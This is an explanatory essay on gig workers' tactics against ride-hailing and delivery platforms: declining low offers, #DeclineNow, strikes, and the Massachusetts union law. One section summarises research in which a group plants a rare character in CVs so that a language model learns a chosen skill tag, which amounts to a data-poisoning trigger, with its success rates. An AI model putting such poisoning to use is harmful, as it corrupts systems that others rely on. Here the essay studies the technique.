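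Whichever explanation is right, drivers who refused more lost less, which is the best evidence so far that refusing low offers helps an individual Uber driver. It is weaker evidence that a driver who usually accepts would gain by refusing more, because drivers who can afford to refuse may also live nearer the good trips or work at busier times.

Many drivers report that it does not. PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, two campaign groups, surveyed 2,552 Uber drivers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Of those who had declined low fares, 73 per cent said that the app then sent them fewer trips or kept sending only low-paying ones, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System*. That figure combines drivers who reported a penalty with drivers who reported no change, and drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Uber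 called the sample unrepresentative and said that it does not punish drivers for turning down trips.

Fear of a penalty can keep drivers accepting offers whether or not the penalty exists. Khurram, a London driver whom Sharp interviewed, took nearly every job because he assumed that someone else would take it if he didn't. One job paid £22 for a 31-mile round trip from Mayfair to Heathrow. Another London driver, Mehmet, said a countdown gave him six seconds to decide, which leaves little time for the arithmetic above.

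### What Uber says about personalised pay

Uber has denied several times that it sets fares by driver. In 2023 two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. Asked about such differences, Uber said that a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings and past trips do not affect fares, as Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) reported. Uber did mention a bonus of $1 a ride for electric cars.

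In February 2024 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company could do better at "targeting different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences or behavioural patterns, and that it now made an estimate for every trip "based on the driver". Uber later said that he meant drivers' tastes, such as a liking for airport runs, and that it was "categorically false" to suggest that it used personal data to set fares, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*.

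Small differences between the fares shown on two phones side by side are poor evidence that Uber personalises them. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), a response to a consumer group's test of passenger prices, says that phones in the same place can report different locations and that prices change within seconds. A driver's fare depends partly on the distance to the passenger, so the same errors would affect it. However, Uber's promise not to personalise prices doesn't cover drivers' pay, because a footnote to its pricing principles limits them to consumer-facing products.

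Uber's denials also concern only the fare, but the company matches drivers with trips partly on how likely they are to accept. If one driver takes any trip and another on the same corner refuses everything below $10, Uber could price each trip without regard to who will drive it, then send the $8 trips to the first driver and the $10 trips to the second. The second driver would earn more even though no fare was personalised. This would fit Uber's denials, Khosrowshahi's remark and Kala's results, though nobody outside the company can confirm that it happens.

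### The #DeclineNow campaign

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, DoorDash couriers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one courier declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). Levy turned down about 99 per cent of his offers.

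The best-known evidence that turning down low offers raises pay is an informal test by a Facebook group of couriers. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports that those who accepted every offer made $12.41 an hour, or 68 cents a mile, over a little more than nine hours. Those who declined selectively made $21.15 an hour, or $1.26 a mile. At these rates, both groups drove 17 or 18 miles an hour. The campaign estimated the cost of running a car at 57.5 cents a mile, the US tax allowance. After that cost, the couriers who accepted everything kept about $2 an hour and the selective ones about $11.50.

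The test shows that declining low offers pays when other couriers accept them. The decliners' results may come entirely from leaving the worst jobs to those couriers. Finding out whether the campaign raised pay overall would require comparing whole towns with many members to whole towns with few, and Bloomberg News found no reliable measure of its effect.

Not all couriers accepted the rule. Amy Lee, a courier near Dallas who wrote about gig work, agreed that selective declining works but objected to a single national minimum because running costs and the supply of orders vary by place. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 figure, and one moderator who said she had suspended hundreds later left because of the atmosphere. Bloomberg News quoted Dubal's view that such shaming may have contributed to any success the group had, because people rarely stick to a joint refusal without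 some penalty for breaking it.

### Why outsiders can gain more than members

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically. An order arrives every minute and goes to a randomly chosen courier among those waiting. The pay starts at $4 and rises by 25 cents with each refusal, and the app then offers the order again, possibly to the same courier. Campaign members decline anything below $7, and everyone else accepts the first offer they get. A delivery takes half an hour, so 30 couriers are enough to carry all the orders.

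With fewer than 30 couriers, the campaign works very well for its members. Hardly any couriers are ever waiting, so an order that a member refuses comes straight back to her, and after twelve refusals it pays $7. She makes two deliveries an hour, so she earns $6 an hour more than an outsider who accepts $4. After costs, which the researchers put at $3.60 a delivery, she keeps $6.80 an hour and he keeps 80 cents. The outsider gains nothing from the campaign, because the orders he gets haven't first been refused by a member.

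When there are more couriers than the work requires, the advantage can reverse. For a member to get the $7, the app must offer the order to members thirteen times in a row. If half of those waiting are members, the chance of this is 1 in 8,192. If nine in ten are members, it is still only about one in four, and the one outsider in every ten takes the remaining three-quarters of orders, at an average of about $5.14. Once that outsider has set off with an order, only members may be left waiting, and the next order climbs to $7. Members therefore need outsiders to be busy most of the time. If 60 couriers are online and half are outsiders, those 30 can carry every order while the members decline offers all evening.

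Sigg and colleagues prove that refusing low offers always raises the average income of all couriers in their model, whatever the size of the group. But the model favours this result by assuming that customers never cancel, however often couriers refuse their orders, and that better pay attracts no new couriers. In practice, each newcomer makes it harder for members to reach $7.

The researchers suggest that members work in shifts. Suppose 48 of 60 couriers are members. If the members split into two shifts, 24 of them and the 12 outsiders are online at any time, so there are 36 couriers for work that needs 30. The share of members online falls from 80 to 67 per cent, so each order is declined fewer times, but far fewer couriers compete for it. Working in shifts is harder than declining offers, which each member can do alone, because members have to keep to a shared timetable.

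Uber drivers have tried to produce a shortage more directly, by logging off together until surge pricing starts and then logging back on. At about $15 an hour, ten minutes offline costs a driver at most $2.50, so a surge worth $5 on the next trip would repay it. But the drivers end the shortage when they return. Higher prices also draw in drivers from elsewhere, which Uber describes as one of their purposes, according to Computer Weekly. A driver who stays online gets the higher fare without giving up the ten minutes. Self-employed drivers who agree on a minimum price or a joint log-off may also be breaking competition law.

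### How small can a group be?

A group can also change the data that a platform's software learns from, and this may take far fewer people. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied the critical mass, which they define as the smallest share of participants that can achieve a given rate of success. In their main example, freelancers want a platform's software to tag them with a particular skill. Members of the group hide an unusual character in their CVs and label those CVs with the skill, so that the software learns to associate the character with the skill.

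The trick depends on rarity. Let *u* be the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the character, and *s* the success rate that the group wants. If the software makes the best possible use of its data, the group needs at most a share *a* of all CVs, where

*a* = *u* / (1 − *s* + *u*)

Reaching a 90 per cent success rate requires about 1 per cent of CVs for a character that appears in one ordinary CV in a thousand, and 9 per cent for one that appears in one in a hundred.

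Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, with more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that assigned ten IT skills. When members could change both the text and the label, fewer than 125 of 25,000 CVs (under 0.5%) were enough. When they could change only the text, they needed about a tenth of the CVs that already had the skill, and even then they could not reliably make that skill the model's top choice. Being tagged with a skill also doesn't guarantee being hired, particularly if many people have the same tag.

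Pay is harder to influence than the meaning software gives to a hidden character in a CV. Almost no ordinary CV contains that character, so the members supply nearly all the evidence about what it means. An $8 offer is common, and the software has a large record of drivers accepting one. If 60 per cent of drivers accept $8 and a random twentieth of all drivers decide to refuse it, acceptance falls to 57 per cent. A platform that sets fares from that record has little reason to raise them much. The research therefore gives drivers less hope of raising the going rate than its tiny percentages suggest.

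Groups can also undermine each other's efforts. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a strategy's success rate could fall from nearly 100 per cent when one group used it alone to about 25 per cent when another group acted at the same time.

Whether a group can hold together depends on how much outsiders benefit. In Hardt and colleagues' account, a worker joins if the benefit to members, less the cost of taking part, exceeds the benefit to those who stay out. If taking part costs $2 a shift and outsiders get half the members' benefit, members must gain more than $4 a shift for joining to make sense. If outsiders get nine-tenths of it, members must gain more than $20. Above the threshold, everyone has a reason to join and the group sustains itself. In a town with too many couriers, where outsiders gain more than members, #DeclineNow never reaches the threshold,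 which may be why its moderators resorted to suspensions.

### How platforms respond

DoorDash told Bloomberg News that couriers are always free to reject orders but that coordinated declining slows deliveries. Couriers who accept at least 70 per cent of their offers can qualify as Top Dashers, which gives them priority for new orders and lets them work when the app limits how many people can log in. A courier who follows the $7 rule may have to refuse most offers, so these benefits go mainly to couriers who undercut the campaign.

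DoorDash also limits what couriers can see. Its app shows a guaranteed minimum and may hide part of a large tip until after the delivery, so an order shown at $13 can pay $20. The company told couriers in 2019 that this gave more of them a chance at valuable orders. It later told NPR that if it showed the full amount, many couriers would keep declining other deliveries, according to KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*. Some #DeclineNow members got around this by running an old version of the app on a cheap Android phone, where a home-screen shortcut still showed the full total.

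Couriers in the same KQED story said DoorDash had cut its lowest base pay from $3 to as little as $2. If each refusal adds 25 cents, an order that starts at $3 reaches $7 after 16 refusals, and one that starts at $2 after 20. Where nine in ten waiting couriers are members, the cut lowers the chance of an order reaching $7 from about 17 per cent to 11. DoorDash could make this cut without changing how refusals work.

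New couriers also weaken the campaign. Dubal told Bloomberg News that DoorDash pays bonuses to attract people who don't know about the $7 rule and accept the orders that members turn down. In her experience, drivers who try to outwit the software are "always really disappointed in the end".

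## Does having somewhere else to go make workers speak up more or less?

Workers can turn down offers or open a second app to avoid a platform's terms without arguing about them. Having these options might make workers less likely to argue or might make arguing safer, and Hirschman gave both answers, more than twenty years apart.

In his 1970 book, Hirschman asked why anyone would get into trouble by speaking up when they could simply leave. *Taking Voice Seriously* (Schoppa, 2022) describes the relationship between exit and voice as hydraulic, since pressure that escapes through exit leaves less to drive voice. If the angriest Uber drivers in a city move to Lyft, for example, Uber keeps the drivers who are least likely to organise a protest. Hirschman did see one way in which exit helps voice, because a firm has more reason to listen to people it might lose.

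In 1989, events in East Germany seemed to prove Hirschman wrong. Large numbers of people fled to West Germany while growing crowds demonstrated in the main cities, and together they brought down the communist government. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the protests closely, pointed out that exit and voice were not supposed to rise together under Hirschman's theory. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) suggested that winning the right to leave changes people, who may then "start behaving as adult and hence as vocal members of their community".

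In East Germany, the people who left and the people who protested were not always the same. In Leipzig in September 1989, demonstrators who wanted to emigrate marched separately from those who wanted to reform the country. The reformers' slogan, "We're staying here", could also mean "You won't get rid of us". So exit and voice can rise together in a country even if each person chooses only one. One explanation is that mass departures showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy. Drivers get no such sign when one of them quietly moves ten hours a week to Lyft.

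### How a rival app makes speaking up cheaper

Carlson, Yeaton and Meier, in *(Partial) Exit and Voice in the Labor Market*, argue that having an alternative can make workers speak up more or less, depending on how severely an organisation can punish its critics. Where punishment is severe, people without an alternative keep quiet. An alternative gives them an escape and may also make the organisation less willing to punish anyone, in case others leave too.

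Suppose a driver earns $800 a week from Uber and thinks organising a log-off carries a one-in-fifty chance of deactivation. If she would have to live on a $300-a-week job for the 20 weeks she needs to find something as good as Uber, deactivation would cost her $10,000, so the expected cost of organising would be $200. If she could earn $700 a week on Lyft instead, those figures would drop to $2,000 and $40. If the protest is worth $100 to her, she would organise it only if she had Lyft to fall back on.

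Someone who leaves an organisation for good usually loses interest in improving it. A driver who has moved half her hours to Lyft still gains from better terms at Uber, but half as much as before, and she can move the hours back if the terms improve. She would also lose half as much if Uber deactivated her account. But organising a protest takes just as much time, so a driver who now works one evening a week for Uber may not bother.

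Earlier studies of employees disagreed. Rusbult and colleagues found in 1988 that good alternatives made people more likely both to leave and to speak up, while Withey and Cooper found a year later that alternatives encouraged leaving but had no relationship with speaking up. Carlson and colleagues think the risk of punishment explains such differences. They also cite a field experiment that removed most of this risk by letting workers complain through an anonymous survey. In that experiment, exit and voice did act as substitutes.

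### Passengers with little to fear

Airline passengers also risk little by complaining about a late flight, since the airline is unlikely to ban them for it. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, matched tweets to or about seven major US airlines, sent between August 2012 and July 2014, with official records of delays. On days when an airline's flights in a city ran late, it received more tweets from people there, and the increase was larger where the airline dominated the airport. In the version published in 2021, they report the same pattern across four million tweets. Passengers with fewer alternatives complained more, as the hydraulic account predicts.

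Gans and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the airline's incentive to respond. In their model, a passenger complains in the hope of compensation, and the airline pays only if keeping the passenger is worth more than the payment. If a passenger would take four more flights and the airline earns $10 on each, a $50 voucher costs more than the $40 of profit it protects. If the airline dominates the airport and earns $40 on each flight, the same voucher protects $160. Passengers complain more at such airports because they are more likely to be compensated.

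The airlines' public replies fit this account. The airlines answered more than a fifth of the tweets, and were more likely to answer people from cities they dominated and people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme. But the replies don't show whether complaints made flights more punctual, a question Miller (2016) raised in comments on a draft for the US Federal Trade Commission.

In the model, the passenger switches airlines if the compensation never comes, so voice still depends on exit. The model is discouraging for drivers because platforms can easily replace them. Working for a second app may make drivers more willing to complain without giving Uber much more reason to respond.

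### What drivers wrote as Lyft grew

Carlson and colleagues tested their argument on uberpeople.net, the largest online forum for ride-hailing drivers. They collected 681,669 posts by 15,489 users in 59 US metropolitan areas between January 2014 and January 2018. In payment data, Lyft's share of Uber and Lyft sales in those areas ranged from zero to 56 per cent. The researchers compared each month's posts with Lyft's share the month before, controlling for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affected every city at once.

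| Gain in Lyft's share | Change on the forum the next month |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 3.6 more posts per user, a rise of more than 25% |
| 10 percentage points | 4 or 5 more active users in the city |
| 20 percentage points | One fewer mention of "fired" or "deactivated" in the city, a fall of about 27% |
| 30 percentage points | One more post in the Lyft section for every three users |
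| 30 percentage points | One more post in the Advocacy section for every nine users |

Drivers in the Lyft section wrote more about contracts and profile photos, which suggests they were signing up. In the Advocacy section, they wrote more about strikes, unions and whether drivers should count as employees. Exit and voice therefore rose together, and drivers wrote less about deactivation even though they were posting more.

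The effect on organising is small. The average city had about 21 active users a month, so even a very large gain for Lyft, of 30 points, would add only two or three Advocacy posts. Of the forum's twelve main sections, only Lyft and Advocacy grew by more than chance would easily explain. Four others, including Pay and Insurance, had larger estimated increases than Advocacy, but those estimates were less precise. Carlson and colleagues also used software to group the words in the posts into 175 topics, and the increase in the topic about strikes fell just short of statistical significance.

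Posting about a strike is also a much smaller step than striking. It takes a few minutes and carries little risk if the driver uses a pseudonym, so posts are a poor place to look for the effect of reduced fear. Some drivers believed that Uber had deactivated people for what they wrote on Twitter or Reddit, and Carlson and colleagues reasonably point out that drivers have few other places to plan anything. But the posts mostly address other drivers, not Uber.

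Mentions of deactivation fell, possibly because drivers feared it less, as the theory predicts, or because Uber removed fewer people. Drivers who spent more time on Lyft may also have had less to say about Uber. The forum posts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A local pay cut may also explain the link between Lyft's market share and talk of striking. If Uber cuts pay in one city, angry drivers may both talk about striking and move to Lyft, whose passengers then get cars sooner, and its share rises. Carlson and colleagues reply that passengers cause most changes in market share, and that talk of signing up for Lyft came after its gains. Their results also held when they used Lyft's share from two or three months earlier. These checks help, but a pay cut could still produce the whole sequence, because slower drivers would sign up, and talk about striking, months after the first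 ones moved.

The posts also predate Uber's move to algorithmic pay. When Uber cut a published rate per mile, every driver in the city had the same complaint at once. Schoppa argues that a sudden shared loss can bring people together when they can't escape it, as when a government raises the price of water. Software that lowers some offers and raises others gives drivers less of a common grievance, regardless of what Lyft offers.

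Schoppa thinks voice is weakest when leaving is moderately easy, so that some of the discontented go but too few to force the organisation to improve. The American ride-hailing market looks rather like that, but Carlson and colleagues' results suggest that workers in this position still speak up to some extent.

### Emigration and strikes in Sweden

*Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2019) measures firmer outcomes than forum posts. It examines how mass emigration from nineteenth-century Sweden to the United States affected the places people left. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove people abroad, especially from places near an emigration port, so the study could compare areas that lost more or fewer people for reasons unrelated to local politics. Higher emigration led to more labour movement members, more strike participation and higher election turnout.

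Joining a union was dangerous because employers could fire or blacklist members. One of the economists suggested on the World Bank's development blog that the chance to emigrate may have made people bolder. This resembles Carlson and colleagues' argument, but the outcome here is real strikes. The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom has since disputed the finding. Emigration also left Swedish employers with fewer workers to choose from, which strengthens those who remain, whereas gig platforms can usually replace workers who leave.

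### Where platform workers find a voice

*A Systematic Review on Worker Voice in the Platform Economy* (Dasgupta, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) covers 91 articles and finds that workers mostly build their own channels for speaking up. They do so for what the review calls mutual aid, organising, visibility and confrontation. Workers swap advice in group chats, form associations, protest in public places and take platforms to court.

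Mutual aid often comes before political organising. Drivers and couriers meet in chat groups, at restaurant pick-up points and in airport car parks, and trade tips on difficult customers and bad jobs. Ford and Honan, whose research the review cites, describe driver communities that each nominate someone to a rapid response team, which helps after an accident, a breakdown or a clash with conventional taxi drivers. Such groups can become political. A member of an Italian riders' union, for example, said that it had grown out of friendships.

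How workers can speak up depends on the work. Couriers can block a street or gather outside a restaurant, while people who do piecework online compete with strangers in other countries and may never meet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ran a public letter-writing campaign to Amazon, using a website that academics had helped to design. The workers asked for recognition as skilled people and for better ways to communicate with the platform. Most of the research concerns work tied to a place. Because 73 of the 91 articles are purely qualitative, they are better at showing how workers speak up than how many do.

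Platforms rarely provide their own channels for workers to speak up. Dasgupta and colleagues think this is because platforms claim to be technology companies that merely connect customers with independent workers, and giving workers a formal say would make the companies look like employers. When platforms do collect workers' views, they mainly want feedback that makes tasks run more efficiently. They may not even need to ask, because Uber, for example, could read public forums to learn what annoys drivers and which protests they are planning, without taking on any duty to reply.

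### Why a second app may not end the silence

Workers may keep quiet because complaining seems pointless, as well as because they fear punishment. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 food couriers in Ireland, Britain and the Netherlands, 44 per cent of whom worked through more than one app. The couriers talked less about retaliation than about how little complaining achieved. One had waited at least 20 minutes for a restaurant to finish an order. The customer complained that the food was cold, and the app immediately lowered the courier's rating. Another lost pay for lateness after the app froze during a delivery, and got an automatic message when he complained through its chat. A third said, "At first, I used to complain all the time. Now I don't bother."

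All three of these couriers worked for several apps. The study doesn't compare them with couriers who used only one, so it can't show whether a second app made a difference. It might not have, because being able to work elsewhere reduces what a courier risks by complaining but doesn't put a person with authority at the other end of the chat.

Duggan and colleagues call this "enforced silence" and suggest that platforms may create it deliberately to avoid the cost of handling grievances. Interviews with couriers can show how the system feels to use, but they are weak evidence of what its designers intended, because a badly staffed support service would produce the same experience.

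Some couriers warned one another about restaurants that treated riders badly, and others then refused those restaurants' orders. Voice made exit more effective in this case, since a restaurant is more likely to notice twenty couriers avoiding it than one. But the couriers were complaining to each other and putting pressure on restaurants, and the platform's own rules did not change.

Workers in Turkey have more to fear. For *Silenced by design*, Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed 41 gig workers there. Many blamed themselves for poor scores because they took the app's measurements to be objective. They also changed their behaviour in advance to avoid penalties. A worker who thinks a low rating is deserved has no reason to complain, however many other apps they could work for. Workers did share grievances and support each other in encrypted chat groups that the platforms couldn't see.

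The state adds to the pressure by routinely suspending strikes on grounds of national security, and fewer than 14 per cent of Turkish workers belong to a union. By Carlson and colleagues' reasoning, people who face such serious risks should gain the most courage from having an alternative, but that alternative has to put them out of reach of punishment. East Germans who reached the West were beyond their government's power, whereas a courier who moves from one Turkish delivery app to another is still subject to the same restrictions on strikes.

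## What have strikes and unions won from platforms?

A courier who complains through an app's support chat rarely reaches anyone who can change the rules. Strikers try to make those people negotiate by costing the company money. Strikes have sometimes won a small pay rise or a public concession, but the companies could withdraw most of these at will. Binding agreements are rarer and have come mainly where the law gives workers a right to bargain.

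### Why platforms can sit out a strike

Platform workers have no shared workplace, and the app doesn't show them who else has stopped working. Dubal, writing for the LPE Project, adds that they depend on the work to very different degrees, so losing a day's pay is much harder for some than for others. She was therefore surprised by the size of the strike of 8 May 2019, two days before Uber's shares began trading. A drivers' group in Los Angeles called it, and drivers joined across the United States and in Nigeria, Australia and Britain. The strike produced no agreement with Uber or Lyft.

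Idle time also protects the companies from strikes. Suppose 1,000 drivers are online on a Friday evening and spend half of it waiting for trips. If drivers can carry passengers for at most 80 per cent of the time, 625 of them could do all the work. The first 375 strikers would make passengers wait longer without stopping many trips. They would also raise the hourly pay of everyone still working by 60 per cent, which would strongly tempt strikers to log back in.

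A platform can respond to a strike by offering a bonus to drivers who keep working. If it pays $30 to each of 1,000 drivers for one evening, it spends $30,000 once. If drivers complete 30,000 trips a week and are striking for another dollar a trip, conceding would cost $30,000 every week. A company that expects the strike to last one evening therefore has little reason to concede.

### Strikes in India, Brazil and Mexico

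Two Indian unions, the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union and the Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers, called a courier strike for 31 December 2025, one of the busiest nights of the year. They wanted better pay and an end to both arbitrary account blocks and ten-minute grocery delivery, which they blamed for accidents. The unions said that more than 170,000 workers had agreed to take part.

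The next day Deepinder Goyal, then head of the company that owns the food app Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit, announced that more than 450,000 couriers had delivered a record 7.5 million orders. The Indian press reported that Zomato had offered 120 to 150 rupees an order at peak times and suspended penalties for refusing work. Goyal replied that higher pay was normal on New Year's Eve. Either way, couriers who strike on the most valuable night of the year give up the highest pay.

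In January 2026 India's labour minister persuaded the grocery apps to drop their ten-minute delivery promise, and Blinkit took it out of its branding. The strike probably helped bring the issue to the minister's attention. But the concession applied to the companies' advertising and gave couriers neither higher pay nor a guaranteed minimum time for a delivery.

Brazilian couriers got part of the raise they struck for. On 31 March and 1 April 2025 they stopped work in dozens of cities, mainly targeting iFood, which handles most of the country's restaurant deliveries. They asked it to raise the minimum for a delivery from 6.50 reais to 10 and the rate per kilometre from 1.50 reais to 2.50. A few weeks later iFood announced a minimum of 7.50 reais for couriers on motorbikes and left the rate per kilometre unchanged. It set the new minimum itself, as Instacart had done, so nothing obliges it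 to keep paying that much.

Mexico's platform workers already have employee status in law. *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (Labor Notes, 2026) reports that hundreds of them stopped work for two hours on 15 May 2026 to demand fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with Uber, Didi and Rappi. Their union said that workers in five states and Mexico City took part. The article's title suggests that they were still defending their employee status more than a month after the strike.

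### Why contractors who bargain together risk breaking the law

In the United States, employees have a legal right to refuse as a group to work for less than a certain wage, but independent contractors who do the same may be fixing prices. The law treats each contractor as a business and forbids competing businesses to agree on what they charge. Congress exempted unions from competition law in the early twentieth century, but it has long been doubtful whether contractors share the exemption.

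In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the antitrust exemption for labour disputes covered jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race until their pay improved. The court said the exemption applied even if the jockeys were contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. Its rulings also apply in Massachusetts, but a union that hopes to represent tens of thousands of drivers would be rash to rely on this case alone.

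The safer route is state-action immunity, a doctrine that lets a state replace competition with regulation if its legislation makes that aim clear and its officials actively supervise the result. In 2015, Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain under the city's supervision. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the city's claim to immunity because Washington State had neither clearly authorised bargaining over fares nor supervised it.

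The drafters of the Massachusetts law had both conditions in mind. Their petition, which LegiPlex reproduces, states that it intends to exempt industry-wide bargaining from state and federal competition law, and it makes state officials responsible for evaluating whatever the two sides agree. A state can't exempt bargaining from federal law just by declaring it exempt, so officials must actually supervise it. Drivers and companies in Massachusetts therefore negotiate what the law calls "recommendations", which are not binding until the state's Secretary of Labor approves them.

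Competition law has also restricted collective bargaining by self-employed platform workers in Europe. In 2020 the Danish competition authority got the cleaning platform Hilfr to drop its minimum price for freelance cleaners, though the cleaners it employed could keep their union rate. The European Commission eased the restriction in 2022 with guidelines under which the EU's ban on price-fixing does not apply to collective agreements by self-employed platform workers.

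### How Massachusetts drivers got a union

In November 2024 about 54 per cent of Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, a ballot measure that gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. The legislature's Special Joint Committee on Initiative Petitions had recommended against enacting it as drafted. The law provides for sectoral bargaining, in which one negotiation covers every company and driver in the industry. Uber then can't save money by paying drivers less than Lyft does, and neither company has to fear that agreeing to a better contract for drivers will give the other an advantage.

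A union can represent all drivers once it has signed cards from 25 per cent of "active" drivers, according to the official summary in the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Question 3*. Cards from 5 per cent entitle it to a list of the other active drivers. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2*, companies list every driver who gave at least five rides in the past six months, and the state counts those above the median number of rides as active.

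About half the listed drivers are active, so a union needs cards from roughly one listed driver in eight to win recognition. If the list has 70,000 names, that is about 8,750 cards. Getting the contact list takes about 1,750 cards, or 2.5 per cent of listed drivers. The Massachusetts Fiscal Alliance, which opposed the measure, wrongly told voters that 2.5 per cent of drivers could force unionisation.

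The list matters a great deal because drivers have no shared workplace. Without it, organisers must look for drivers in airport car parks and chat groups, and can't tell whom they have missed. The App Drivers Union, a joint venture of the Machinists' union and Local 32BJ of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), collected enough cards by May 2026. The state certified it on 22 May as the exclusive representative of drivers for Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*.

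Most accounts put the number of drivers at about 70,000, although the union has also used a figure of 100,000. The agreement excludes food delivery, so drivers who also work for Uber Eats will have a union for only some of their work. Drivers do not have to pay dues and can continue to work for several companies.

### What the union can do if talks fail

The union has leverage even without a log-off. If the two sides have no agreement 180 days after certification, either can ask for a mediator. If they still have none 30 days after the mediator's appointment, either can ask for arbitration. The arbitrator then writes the terms, subject to the Secretary of Labor's approval. American unions of employees can't normally require arbitration of a first contract, and companies can delay one for years.

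The law also sets out what the arbitrator should consider. Pay should cover the real cost of living, may "substantially exceed" any minimum wage and should be enough that drivers don't need public benefits (Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, 2024). The arbitrator must also weigh what the companies can afford and the effect on their service, and consider procedures that require a company to have just cause to remove a driver. A company that stalls therefore risks terms it would not have accepted in negotiations.

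But the union takes a risk too. Before the state appoints an arbitrator, it holds a vote among drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter, or about eight a week. They choose between sending the dispute to arbitration and removing the union. Since a company can also request arbitration, it can force a vote on the union's survival if it thinks drivers are disappointed. Du and Pastreich, the deputy general counsel and president of Local 32BJ, describe this vote as a way to send unresolved issues to arbitration and don't mention that drivers can also vote to remove the union.

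If the union and the companies reach agreement themselves, the same group of drivers votes on it. The Secretary of Labor then allows up to 30 days for comments and has another 60 to decide, so a contract that drivers ratified at the end of December might not take effect until the end of March. Terms can last up to three years, but the Secretary can modify them in that time if market conditions change, after hearing from both sides. Uber or Lyft could therefore ask the state to lower an agreed rate but could not cut it alone.

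### The Massachusetts talks

Bargaining began in August 2026 with a union committee of about 100 members. By 17 November, the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration, the procedure for individual disputes under the contract (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). They still disagreed about what must happen before a company deactivates an account, and they had not discussed pay.

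The union's principal officer, Mike Vartabedian, told Solis that the companies had locked out drivers because they shared a name with someone else. Some drivers had failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft said that drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. The two positions are fairly close, since a company could suspend a driver at once after an allegation of assault and still have to show evidence within a few days, with pay for the lost time if the allegation proved false. The harder question is who decides disputed cases, because a grievance procedure binds the company only if an outsider can overrule it.

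Drivers rallied in Boston that day. GBH's *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026) reported thousands. Only some drivers took part in the demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how many would refuse to work.

The union then planned to present its pay demands, which are that drivers keep 80 per cent of each fare and are also paid for time and mileage (Marinelli 2026, *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract*). Andy Méndez, a union coordinator, said that the platforms now kept 70 to 75 per cent. Drivers interviewed in 2024 had put the platforms' share at 50 to 65 per cent. Both ranges are far above Fisher's estimates of 34 to 39 per cent for Uber nationally. Drivers may remember the worst trips best, and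 take rates vary from trip to trip.

Uber could get round a rule giving drivers a percentage of the fare by raising its booking fee, as it could with a commission cap. If a passenger pays $40 and Uber first takes a $10 booking fee, the driver's 80 per cent is $24 instead of $32. Even a carefully defined share doesn't pay drivers for waiting time.

A 2024 settlement with the state attorney general already guarantees Massachusetts drivers $32.50 an hour, but only for the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. Victoria Acosta, a driver and union leader, told Marinelli that a 30-minute, 20-mile trip paid her $18. That is $36 an hour, so the guarantee adds nothing. If she waits 15 minutes for the request and drives back empty for another 15, she earns $18 for the full hour, before paying for fuel. A contract that paid for those 30 unpaid minutes would add more to her income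 than a modest rise in the guaranteed rate.

Mediation became available on 18 November, when the 180 days ran out. Even if the state had appointed a mediator that day, neither side could have asked for arbitration before 18 December. No contract had been announced by early December, so the drivers had a binding procedure but no new terms yet.

### California and Illinois

Other states have copied the model. Phenomenal World's *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* compares the three laws. The driver numbers in the table come from the campaigns themselves.

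| State | Drivers | Cards for the contact list | Cards for certification | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 70,000 | 5% of active drivers | 25% of active drivers | Talks since August 2026 |
| California | 800,000 | 10% of active drivers | 30% of active drivers | Union certified in September 2026 |
| Illinois | 100,000 | 10% of active drivers | 30% of active drivers | Law enacted in August 2026 |

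California legislators agreed with Uber and Lyft to pass the union bill together with one that reduced the insurance the companies had to carry, according to Abridged's *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026). The state certified the SEIU-backed California Gig Workers Union on 9 September. The union planned to survey drivers before bargaining, so a contract is further away in California than in Massachusetts.

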